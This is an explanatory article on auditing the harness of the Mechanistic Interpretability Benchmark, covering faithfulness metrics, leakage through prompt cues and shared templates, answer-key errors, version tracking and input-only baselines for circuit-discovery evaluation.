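# Checking the evaluation harness of an interpretability benchmark: leakage audits, answer-key checks and prompt versioning

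## What a circuit benchmark measures and what its harness contains

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of this work on language models is a search for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carry out a given behaviour. Typical components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at one position. Researchers have developed many methods for finding circuits and have often tested each one differently. A benchmark scores these methods on the same models and tasks.

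The score depends on both the method and the harness, which is everything between a submitted method and its score: the prompts, the paired inputs, the answer key, the model and tokenizer settings, the scoring code and, in some benchmarks, a judge who grades written explanations. An error in any of these can change the score even when the method stays the same.

A prominent example is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues presented in *MIB* (2025). *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) lists it among the environments that make a circuit's quality easier to test.

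### The indirect object task

One of MIB's tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which is now one of the most studied tasks in the field. One MIB prompt begins "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership" and ends "Nick offered a nail to". The correct next word is John. To produce it, a model has to use the fact that Nick appears twice and is the giver. Small models do this well; GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, completes 92% of MIB's public test prompts correctly.

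The usual way to test a circuit that a method returns for this behaviour is to ablate everything outside it, replacing each outside component's activation to remove what that component contributes. The replacement can be zero, a mean over many inputs, or the component's value on another input. MIB uses the last of these. It pairs the clean prompt, the one under test, with a counterfactual prompt that differs in a chosen respect. For the Nick and John sentence, the counterfactual ends "Bob offered a nail to". Components outside the circuit then take the values they would have computed for the Bob sentence, while the circuit runs on the Nick sentence. One argument for this kind of ablation is that each component takes only values it would take on a real input. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* found, for three circuits from the literature, that measured scores depend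 heavily on details such as the choice of ablation.

### From logits to faithfulness

A language model assigns every token a raw score, or logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The logit difference, m, is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a contrast answer, which is the wrong answer the harness compares it with. Here m is the logit of John minus the logit of Nick.

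Three values of m go into the score. Suppose the full model gives m(full) = 4 and the circuit, with everything else ablated, gives m(circuit) = 2. The third value comes from the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. Under counterfactual ablation the empty circuit behaves in effect like the model reading the Bob sentence, where Nick and John are equally plausible recipients, so m(empty) = 0 is a reasonable illustration. Faithfulness is then

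f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)) = (2 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.50.

The circuit recovers half of the difference in preference for John between the empty circuit and the full model. A circuit with f = 0 recovers none of that difference, and one with f = 1 matches the full model.

f can fall below 0 or exceed 1, so reading it as a percentage can mislead. Full models contain components that work against the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves these out can favour John more strongly than the full model does. If m(circuit) = 6, for example, f is 1.50. A circuit may also keep the components that favour Nick and lose those that favour John. If m(circuit) = −1, f is −0.25, which is worse than the empty circuit.

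Mueller and colleagues write the logit difference with the opposite sign, subtracting the correct answer's logit from the logit of the answer to the counterfactual. This doesn't affect f, because the sign change cancels between numerator and denominator. For the same reason, faithfulness can't detect a completely inverted answer key, although the full model's accuracy against that key would fall sharply. If a key named Nick as correct and John as the contrast on every prompt, all three values of m would change sign and f would still be 0.50.

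### Turning ten values of f into CPR and CMD

Each f describes one circuit, but a method can usually return circuits of any size, depending on where the researcher sets the cut-off. Mueller and colleagues therefore evaluate each method at ten sizes, each a limit on the proportion of the model's edges (its connections) that the circuit may include. The limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and so on in the same pattern up to 1, which is the whole model. They derive two numbers from the curve of faithfulness against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a method scores well by finding the components that help the model do the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. The best score is 0, and a method scores well by finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour,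 including whatever makes it worse at the task.

The trapezoidal rule gives both areas. For each pair of neighbouring sizes, it multiplies the average of the two heights by the distance between the sizes, then adds up the results. A hypothetical method whose f is 0 up to size 0.01 and then 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0 at the larger sizes would score as follows.

| Range of sizes | f at the two ends | Contribution to CPR | Contribution to CMD |
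|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0 and 0 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 0 and 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.360 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.2 and 1.0 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| Total | | 1.085 | 0.154 |

The range from 0.5 to 1 takes up half of the horizontal axis, while all the circuits with at most a tenth of the edges fit in about a tenth of it. The small circuits that a human might hope to read therefore have little weight in either number. This is easy to miss because the paper's illustration of the two areas uses a logarithmic axis.

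The circuit of size 1 is the full model, so f = 1 there by definition. A method that recovered nothing at any smaller size would still get a CPR of about 0.25 from the last strip, and a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits in Mueller and colleagues' results do about as poorly, with CMD values between 0.68 and 0.75.

In practice, f can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that used MIB. Its tables include EAP, a method that uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect without ablating the edges one at a time. With mean ablation, EAP has a CPR of 0.13 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, and a CPR below 0.25 requires a negative f at some size. EAP-IG-inputs, a refinement of EAP, reaches 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, which requires an f well above 1.

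The second method's CMD in the same setting is 0.04. This score and the method's CPR describe different circuits, because MIB's implementation ranks a method's edges differently for each metric. If both scores came from the same curve, CMD would be at least the distance between CPR and 1, which is 2.20 here.

Neither metric has a known best or worst value for a real network. Mueller and colleagues therefore added a model that they trained to contain a known IOI circuit, following the earlier InterpBench project. For that model they report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one.

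### MIB's tracks, tasks and fixed pairs

Everything so far belongs to MIB's circuit localization track. Its other track, causal variable localization, concerns single concepts inside a model. A submission names a place in the network and a featurizer, a function that re-describes the activations there in a way that should isolate the concept. For example, the concept might be the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The clean prompt is "17+25=", which needs a carry, and the counterfactual is "30+47=", which does not. The harness runs a small hand-written addition algorithm on the clean prompt with the carry forced to the counterfactual's value, so the algorithm outputs 32 instead of 42. It then transplants the submitted features from the language model's counterfactual run into its clean run. The pair counts as a success if the language model also outputs 32, and the score is the share of pairs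 that succeed. On IOI, the score is instead the squared error between the algorithm's logits and the model's.

Both tracks cover four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The causal variable track adds RAVEL, which concerns attributes of cities such as their country and language. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and MCQA and ARC because researchers had not. The datasets range from 260 colour questions to tens of thousands of arithmetic queries. Apart from the specially trained one, the models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

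Each prompt has its own set of counterfactuals: eight for IOI, seven for arithmetic, nine for MCQA and four for ARC. Only some of these change the correct answer. In a colour question whose answer is "D. pink", moving pink to third place changes the answer to C, whereas replacing the salmon in the question with a banana leaves it at D. The mapping from prompts to counterfactuals must be fixed so that every submission is tested on the same pairs, because the pair largely defines the task. As Mueller and colleagues observe, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct recipient over a random name, and a circuit for that is not necessarily a circuit for IOI.

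### One prompt from template to leaderboard

The Nick and John sentence starts as a template with slots for three names, a place and an object. MIB's generator has 43 such templates and fills the slots from lists of 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects. The simplest fault is a mistake in a template. In the April 2025 text of the MIB paper, one arithmetic template ends in "A:" for addition but not for subtraction. This may only be a typesetting error. But if the models received the prompts in that form, part of any difference between addition and subtraction would come from punctuation.

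The generator next writes the counterfactual by putting Bob in the third slot. Ablation copies activations position by position, so the two sentences have to line up token by token. If the tokenizer split a name in two, every later word would shift by one place, and components would receive values from the wrong word. Mueller and colleagues therefore check that each name is a single token in all their models.

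The record for the prompt also holds a list of choices, John and Nick, and an answer key of 0, which points to the first item. The Bob sentence has no correct answer. Its choices are John, Nick and Bob, and its key is −1. Such code is usually written in Python, where an index of −1 returns the last item of a list. A scoring script that didn't treat −1 as a special marker would take Bob as the counterfactual's answer and raise no error. It would then measure John against Bob, which is a different task from John against Nick.

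Before comparing circuits, Arad and colleagues check that the model can do the task, keeping only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Accuracy can be scored in more than one way. Greedy scoring checks whether the token the model would actually produce is correct, while ranked-choice scoring checks only whether the correct answer is the most probable of the listed choices, so it never gives a lower score. Llama-3.1 gets 69% on IOI under greedy scoring but still appears in the IOI results, so the 75% threshold presumably refers to ranked-choice scoring.

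Participants in the shared task uploaded either an importance score for every edge, from which the harness cut circuits of each size, or nine ready-made circuits. The tenth circuit, of size 1, is the full model, so participants don't upload it and the scoring code must add it. Without it, the score omits the area between sizes 0.5 and 1, and a perfect method's CPR falls from about 1 to about 0.5.

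The harness then runs the model on the private test set and averages over prompts. The published formula is compatible with either averaging m before computing f or computing f for each prompt and then averaging, and the two can give different results. Suppose there are two prompts with m(empty) = 0. The full model has m = 4 on the first and m = 1 on the second, and the circuit has m = 2 and m = 1. Averaging m first gives f = 0.60, while averaging the two values of f gives 0.75.

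The last step combines the tasks into a leaderboard row. MIB shows a plain average and a column called Score, which averages the values after passing each through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so that no single column dominates. The two averages can rank methods in opposite orders. For example, a method with CPR values of 3.2 and 0.3 has a higher plain average than one with 1.6 and 1.6 (1.75 to 1.60) but a lower sigmoid average (0.77 to 0.83).

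### Leakage, wrong keys and unrecorded changes

Most of the faults that concern a benchmark's builder fall into three kinds, which need different repairs.

Leakage is any route from the supplied material to the scored answer that bypasses the computation the benchmark is meant to test. If the recipient were the second person named in every IOI prompt, a component that favoured second names would favour John without comparing which name occurs twice. It would do the same on the Bob sentence, so the cue would also shift m(empty), the zero point of the score. Fixing this would mean changing the prompts and their pairing, since every label in the dataset could already be correct.

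A wrong answer key makes the harness count the wrong thing as correct, even if the prompts are sound. The key can be an algorithm instead of a list of answers, as in MIB's causal variable track, where the algorithm is written by hand. The April 2025 text of the paper sets the carry to 1 when the two ones digits sum to more than 10, but the condition should be 10 or more. Under the printed rule, 17 + 23 comes to 30, and the carry is wrong for the 9 of 100 possible pairs of ones digits that sum to exactly 10. If the code follows the printed rule, a method that found the model's true carry feature could lose marks on those pairs. The fix is to correct the key and rerun the stored submissions.

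If a version change goes unrecorded, readers can mistake two scores for comparable ones, even when both versions are free of error. Harnesses do change after release. The code listing of mib-bench, the account that hosts MIB's leaderboard, shows 108 commits (saved changes), one of them labelled "Fix for ARC submissions". The data can change too. Mueller and colleagues list 10,000 private test prompts for IOI, while Arad and colleagues list 1,000. For EAP with counterfactual ablation, on MCQA in Llama-3.1, Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of 0.18 and Arad and colleagues report 0.09. The most likely reason is a different test split, because Arad and colleagues scored on the private split, which has only 50 questions for this task. But a change in the scoring code could produce the same gap, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

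## How leakage raises or lowers a circuit's score

A prompt can contain its own answer without leakage, as in IOI and MIB's colour questions. In IOI, the model reads the name John in the first clause and has to produce it at the end. The task is to choose between two names, so both have to be in the prompt. MIB's colour questions reveal even more, with one stating that a box is brown, asking what colour the box is, and listing brown as choice D. These questions include the colour so that the model needs no outside knowledge, and the score then reflects only whether it can match an answer to its letter.

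Leakage, by contrast, lets a component reach the right answer without doing the intended computation. If D were the correct answer to most of the colour questions, a component that always favoured D would do well without matching the box's colour to a choice. The position of the right choice counts as a leak, and the sentence about the brown box doesn't, only because of the computation the builder intended. The builder therefore has to write that computation down before anyone can audit the prompts.

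Leakage can affect a circuit benchmark through the model or through the method used to find the circuit. A cue in the prompt may let the model favour the correct answer through a shortcut. The method may also find its circuit on prompts so similar to the test prompts that the circuit fits their wording more than the task.

In the standard IOI prompts, the giver is the last person named before the blank, so a model can always get the right answer by choosing the name that isn't last. It can also get the right answer by choosing the name that occurs only once. If the benchmark is meant to test whether a model detects the repetition, the first rule is a shortcut.

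The cases below start from the earlier example, where m(full) = 4, m(circuit) = 2, m(empty) = 0 and f = 0.50. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | m(full) | m(circuit) | m(empty) | m(circuit) / m(full) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cue in both prompts | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut in the clean prompt only, outside the circuit | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
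| Shortcut in the clean prompt only, inside the circuit | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Circuit that contains nothing but the shortcut | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Test prompts that share templates with the discovery prompts | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

### A cue in both prompts

With the earlier cue, the recipient is always the second person named. Suppose the components that favour second names push John up by 2 on both prompts, so m(empty) is 2. Suppose also that the full model still reaches 4, so the intended computation now supplies only the other 2. The circuit recovers half of that, as before, and the cue adds its full 2, so m(circuit) is 3. This holds whether the components that carry the cue are inside or outside the circuit, because they behave the same way on both prompts.

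The plain ratio m(circuit)/m(full) rises from 0.50 to 0.75, even though the circuit is no better at the task. Wang and colleagues used this ratio in 2023 when they reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference, without subtracting an empty circuit's score. MIB's faithfulness metric subtracts that score, so it stays at (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.50.

The subtraction makes f more sensitive to errors because it shrinks the denominator from 4 to 2. An error of 0.2 in m(circuit) now moves f by 0.10 instead of 0.05, and small errors in m(full) and m(empty) also have twice the effect. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) resampled each 200-prompt test set many times, in pairs, and recorded the gap in f that 95% of the pairs stayed within. The median gap was 5.6 percentage points, and all but one of the test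 sets had a gap below 22 points. The extreme case was a set of prompts about objects in coloured boxes, run on Qwen2.5-7B, where m(empty) was almost equal to m(full) and the gap was about 122 points. They left this set out of their analysis.

A leak was probably not the cause in that instance. Qwen answers only 57% of those prompts correctly, with two objects to choose from, so the full model can hardly favor the right answer by much. A small denominator can therefore mean that the prompts leak or that the model can't do the task, and f alone can't distinguish the two. The score is also unstable on single prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that when circuits score extremely poorly on individual prompts, the full model's response to those prompts tends to be small. They attribute these poor scores mostly to the definition of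 the metric, not to defects in the circuits.

### A shortcut in the clean prompt only

The rule "not the last name", by contrast, makes Nick less likely in the Nick sentence, which favours John. In the Bob sentence it makes Bob less likely and leaves John and Nick equally likely. The counterfactual contains no cue that affects the score, so m(empty) stays at 0 and the shortcut's whole effect appears in m(full).

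Suppose the shortcut raises m for the full model by 2, to 6. A method that returns the same circuit as before, without the components that carry the shortcut, still gets m(circuit) = 2, but f falls to 2/6 = 0.33. The method loses a third of its score for omitting a shortcut that the benchmark was not meant to test.

If the circuit includes those components, m(circuit) is 4 and f is 0.67. Half of that value comes from the shortcut. Both of MIB's metrics would score this circuit better than the one without the shortcut, because the shortcut raises the curve (CPR) and brings it closer to 1 (CMD). A circuit with only the shortcut would get 2/6 = 0.33, the same as a circuit with half of the intended computation and no shortcut, so the harness can't rank one above the other.

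There is good evidence that a high f can hide a mixture of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran the gradient-based method EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a set of prompts that was half addition and half entity binding, and kept 5% of the edges. An entity-binding prompt says which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. The circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit found on entity binding alone scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and 98% of its edges also appeared in at least one of the other two circuits. Someone who saw only the mixed-prompt circuit's two scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

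The tasks don't have to be mixed evenly. In GPT-2, IOI prompts needed to make up only 30% of the discovery set for the resulting circuit to reach 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone. The other prompts asked the model to continue a repeated sequence. If a shortcut behaves like a small task of its own, a cue that works in a minority of prompts could be enough to bring its components into the circuit, though this extrapolates from whole tasks to shortcuts. A mixed discovery set also doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. When Rai and colleagues used the cruder EAP instead, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

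### Test prompts that resemble the discovery prompts

Leakage can occur through the discovery method even when the prompts contain no cue that the model could exploit. Such a method averages each edge's effect over the discovery prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. If all of those prompts come from a few templates, the method will keep some edges that matter only for those templates' wording. These edges help on test prompts with the same wording, but on other prompts they take up space in the circuit without helping.

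Suppose the circuit gets m = 3 on test prompts built from the discovery templates and m = 2 on prompts built from new ones, while the full model gets 4 and the empty circuit gets 0 on both. The harness reports f = 0.75 with the discovery templates but would report 0.50 with the new ones. Because m(full) and m(empty) are the same in both cases, checking them would not reveal the leakage.

Mueller and colleagues guard against leakage between splits in IOI by using separate templates, names, places and objects for the training, validation, public test and private test splits. However, MIB's public splits reuse some templates and names from Wang and colleagues' original dataset, so a researcher who developed a method on the original prompts may already have tuned it to some of the public test material. An audit of the data splits should check for this kind of overlap.

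### What paired inputs leave untested

Components outside the circuit behave as they would on the Bob sentence, so they still supply whatever the two sentences have in common, and the circuit has to supply only what differs.

*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* explains that replacing an activation with a mean, or with its value on another input, deletes the information that varies and preserves what is constant. Mean ablation therefore also preserves shared information, but only what is constant across all the prompts in the average, rather than across the two prompts in a pair. The table below applies this to the Nick sentence.

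| What the prompt conveys | Zero ablation | Mean over prompts with three unrelated names | MIB's Bob sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name comes next | removed | kept | kept |
| The candidates are Nick and John | removed | removed | kept |
| Nick occurs twice | removed | removed | removed |

The middle row matters most for MIB. Both candidate names remain in the first clause of the Bob sentence, so the edge that carries John's identity from that clause to the attention head that writes the answer has the same value in both runs. A method can therefore leave that edge out of the circuit without lowering its score. In the older IOI set-up, the replacement prompts had three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi, so a circuit without that edge would have passed the head one of those names instead. Both tasks are called IOI, but MIB's tests only the choice between two names supplied from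 outside the circuit, while the older one also tests whether the circuit carries the names to the head.

This is what Mueller and colleagues mean in practice when they say that the counterfactual largely defines the task, and they say the same of the metric. If the metric is the logit difference between John and Nick, a component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't affect the score, even if the model would never produce a name without it.

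The choice of prompt pair also determines which prompts a cue affects. A component that favours second names favours John in the Bob sentence, which is why the cue raised m(empty) to 2 in the table of cases. If the counterfactual had been about Gary, Nora and Naomi, the same component would have favoured Nora and left John and Nick equal. The ordering cue would then have acted as a shortcut only in the clean prompt, raising or lowering f depending on whether the circuit contained it.

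A component can appear unused because the ablation didn't test it. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* demonstrates this on a tiny model that researchers compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Earlier work had counted this edge as part of the true circuit because setting it to zero breaks the model. But replacing the edge's value with its value on another input changes nothing the model uses. Three discovery methods that used or approximated this kind of replacement therefore seemed unable to recover the whole circuit when compared with an answer key that included the edge. When the reference circuit left out edges of this kind, all three methods recovered it perfectly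 (two of them after the researchers had adapted them to ablate single edges).

### Circuits on changed prompts

A circuit that captures how a model does a task should still work when the wording changes. Rai and colleagues tested this with 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants changed the prompt's complexity, for instance by adding a third person to IOI, and others changed its syntax or vocabulary. For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the edges. They then scored the circuit on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and from others that differed in one respect. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit from another variant scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than the resampling gap described above.

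| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Each of the 136 pairs involves two transfers, and 100 of the 272 transfers failed. One of the clearest failures is IOI in GPT-2 when "Person X" and "Person Y" replace first names. The circuit from the name prompts recovers 56% of the model's behaviour on the letter prompts, while the letter prompts' own circuit recovers 83%. On the name prompts, the letter-prompt circuit recovers 60% and the name-prompt circuit 73%. GPT-2 gets more than 98% of both kinds of prompt right, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The gap also doesn't seem to be an artefact of gradient estimates, because with direct ablation of each edge, the name-prompt circuit scores 0.62 on the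 letter prompts and the letter-prompt circuit scores 0.90.

The difference between 56% and 83% also roughly measures how much a method can gain when its test prompts resemble its discovery prompts. A harness that drew both sets from the letter variant would report 83%, and a reader who took that as a measure of IOI in general would overestimate the name circuit's performance by 27 points. Part of the difference may come from the model using other components for letters. The experiment can't distinguish a circuit that fits its prompts too closely from a model that does the same task in two ways, but in both cases the benchmark score holds only for prompts like the ones tested.

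Some of the failures are small. One entity-binding circuit counts as a failure with 92% against 98%, barely outside the resampling gap. Other failures are very large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask for the first of eight objects scores 0.27 on prompts that ask for the eighth, while the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.93. The results for arithmetic and sequence completion suggest that not every rewording breaks a circuit. When an addition question was phrased in words in three different ways, every circuit scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on all three.

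Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement (whether a singular or plural verb should follow), written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. They conclude that averaging over many templates doesn't produce the circuit for a task, because no single such circuit exists. The transfer results don't support a claim this strong. Even when transfer failed in both directions between two variants, their circuits had between 30% and 48% of their combined edges in common. The overlap was 58% for circuits from two halves of the same variant and under 3% for random sets of edges.

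Coarser circuits look more stable, possibly because they contain components that many tasks share. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks in five models and found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent within most tasks. But they were not specific to those tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were more specific and much less consistent. The lack of specificity is compatible with the poor transfer between addition and entity binding, because the two experiments test different things. If every task needs certain early components, removing them will damage every task, but keeping only those components won't be enough to perform any task.

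### If the model really uses the shortcut

One could object that a circuit is a claim about what the model does, regardless of what the benchmark's builder intended. If the model completes the Nick sentence partly by avoiding the last name, a circuit without the components that do this is incomplete, and 0.33 is a fair score for it. The objection is especially strong for CMD, which is designed to reward circuits that fully reproduce the model's behaviour.

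This seems right about the circuit, but it doesn't settle what the score is evidence for. If the components that avoid the last name belong in the circuit, the task description should include avoiding the last name, and nobody should cite the result as showing how the model detects a repeated name. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* treats the decision to output a name in the same way. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include that decision, and mean ablation if they take it as given.

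Whether there is a shortcut can depend on how the task is described. The rule "not the last name mentioned" is a shortcut if the task is to find the name that occurs only once, but it is almost the task itself if the task is to exclude the giver. One of Rai and colleagues' IOI variants bears on which rule the models follow. It inserts a sentence about the recipient, so that both names occur twice and repetition alone no longer identifies the answer, but the giver is still the last name mentioned. GPT-2's accuracy drops to 68%, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stay at 99.8% and 100%. This may be because GPT-2 depends heavily on repetition and the larger models have another way to find the answer. But the inserted sentence also makes the prompt longer and harder, which could account for some of GPT-2's drop.

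A more exact description usually covers fewer prompts. Rai and colleagues accept this and argue that a circuit's scope should be the set of examples that rely on the same computation, not everything under a task's name. They leave open the problem of working out what those examples have in common. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, or predict how intervening on a circuit will affect prompts in a new template, because the number of possible templates has no limit.

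The objection is also weaker for the other kinds of leakage. When both prompts contain a cue, a circuit earns no credit under f for carrying it, so a builder who believes the cue is part of how the model works has to change the counterfactual before the benchmark can measure it. Shared templates are a flaw in how the method is evaluated, and redescribing what the model does would not remove them.

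## Auditing prompts and data splits for leakage

In MIB's public IOI prompts, the recipient always seems to be the second person named. Two public files in MIB's IOI format use ten templates each, and in the first 16 prompts of each file, the giver comes first and the recipient second. If the order were random, the chance of all 32 prompts having this order would be about one in four billion.

An audit has to find cues like this and then check whether they change any circuit's score. It has six steps. The failure criteria are working rules because the field has no agreed thresholds.

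| Step | Output | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended route from prompt to answer | A sentence naming the computation, with lists of what the model may and may not use | Two readers disagree about whether a cue is allowed |
| 2. Compare clean and counterfactual prompts token by token | The tokens that change and the features that stay constant | The prompts don't align, or a constant feature outside the allowed list predicts the answer |
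| 3. Run input-only baselines | An accuracy for each baseline, with the number of prompts | Accuracy is further from chance than sampling error explains |
| 4. Read m(empty) for each template | One value per template, beside m(full) and the expected value | The gap from the expected value is a sizeable share of m(full) |
| 5. Neutralise the suspected cue and score again | f before and after the change | f moves more than it does after an irrelevant edit |
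| 6. Search the splits for shared material | Counts of shared prompts, templates, names and underlying problems | Any shared prompt, or other sharing that the benchmark's description rules out |

Only step 5 needs circuits. With counterfactual ablation, the other steps need only the prompts and ordinary runs of the full model, because the empty circuit behaves like the full model run on the counterfactual prompt.

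### The intended route and the prompt pairs

For IOI, the intended route could be the one Wang and colleagues describe in their account of the circuit. The model finds all the names so far, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. The auditor should add what the model may rely on (a name comes next, and the candidates are Nick and John) and what it may not (the order of the names, the template, or a general preference for some names). If two readers of this description disagree about whether "not the last name mentioned" is an acceptable way of doing the task or a shortcut, the description needs another sentence before the audit continues.

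The token-by-token comparison is quick for the Nick and Bob sentences, which differ only in the third name and keep Nick and John in the same order. The auditor should also list what stays constant across the whole set of clean prompts, because a reader checking one pair at a time can't tell that the recipient always comes second.

MIB stores eight counterfactuals for each IOI prompt, and their effects on the order cue differ greatly. Suppose, as before, that m(full) is 4, with 2 coming from the repeated name and 2 from a preference for second names, and that the two effects add. The table lists the three names in each counterfactual in order of appearance, with m still measured as John minus Nick.

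| Names in the counterfactual | From repetition | From order | m(empty) | m(full) − m(empty) | Part of that difference due to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick, John, Bob | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nick, John, John | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| John, Nick, Nick | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| John, Nick, John | −2 | −2 | −4 | 8 | 4 |
| Max and Fred (four versions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The order cue cancels when the new giver is Bob or John, but with Max and Fred it makes up half of what the circuit has to recover. The pair that only swaps the first two names tests only order, since John is the right answer in both sentences. A builder who changed the counterfactual to fix another problem could therefore let the cue affect the score without changing any clean prompts.

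None of the eight can separate "occurs twice" from "comes last", because any name that occurs twice is also the last one mentioned. If the written route specifies detecting repetition, IOI fails this step and needs new prompts, such as ones in which both names occur twice.

### Input-only baselines

Scoring a predictor on only part of the input became prominent in 2018 in work on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers had written many of the hypotheses, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) argues that the framing of the task shaped what they wrote. In one example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on a loading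 dock, and the neutral one is that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. The vague count and the invented motive are both hints to the label that a model can use without the premise.

A simple text classifier that saw only the hypotheses correctly labeled 67% of one large natural language inference dataset, compared with about a third for always choosing the most common of the three labels. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended that reports on future datasets include it.

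An auditor can apply the same test to a circuit benchmark with little change. For IOI, a position baseline always picks the second name. It scores 100% on the 32 public prompts, but would score 50% on a balanced set. A template baseline picks whichever position was right most often for that template in the training prompts. This catches a set in which the order is balanced overall but the recipient always comes second with "gave" and first with "offered". A name baseline picks whichever of the two names is more often the recipient in the training prompts. MIB's names include April, Summer, Will and London, which are also ordinary words or places, so a model may favour or avoid some of them for reasons unrelated to the task. For the multiple-choice tasks, the auditor can test one baseline that always picks the most common correct letter and another that always picks the longest option. Length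 seems most likely to matter in ARC, because people who write exam questions may take more care over the correct option.

The last baseline runs the benchmark's own model on the prompt without the part that determines the answer. In IOI that part is the third name, which the Bob sentence already removes. The model should then prefer John to Nick on half of the prompts, but only if recipients come first as often as they come second. In MIB's public prompts, a model with even a slight preference for second names would score far above 50%.

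The opening statement of each colour question determines the answer. If "A box is brown" is deleted, nothing in the question favours brown, and accuracy should fall to 25%. But one of MIB's questions is about a pink salmon, and a model can guess that answer without reading the statement. Testing the model with the opening statements removed would show how often outside knowledge is enough.

A benchmark can pass all of these checks and still leak. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) built datasets with trivial cues that needed both halves of the input, so a full model could exploit them but a hypothesis-only model could not. It then looked for a similar cue in real data. A hypothesis-only classifier reached 70.1%, and adding a single word of the premise, too little to convey what the premise says, raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the first classifier had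 got wrong. IOI's "not the last name" shortcut has the same structure. It uses the third name, which the deciding-part baseline removes, so that baseline would score 50% on a balanced set even though the shortcut remained.

Hewitt and Liang introduced a different control in 2019, for probes. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. In the control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe that learns these labels well can memorise words, so its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence that the model represents that property. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task.

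This test suits MIB's causal variable track because submissions there include a trained featurizer. The auditor could assign each pair of ones digits a random "carry", train the same featurizer on it, and see whether the score falls to its floor. For circuits, the nearest current equivalents are controls on the method. Arad and colleagues list random circuits beside the submitted ones, and Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating another task's. Neither comparison tests whether the prompts give the answer away, so a benchmark also needs input-only baselines.

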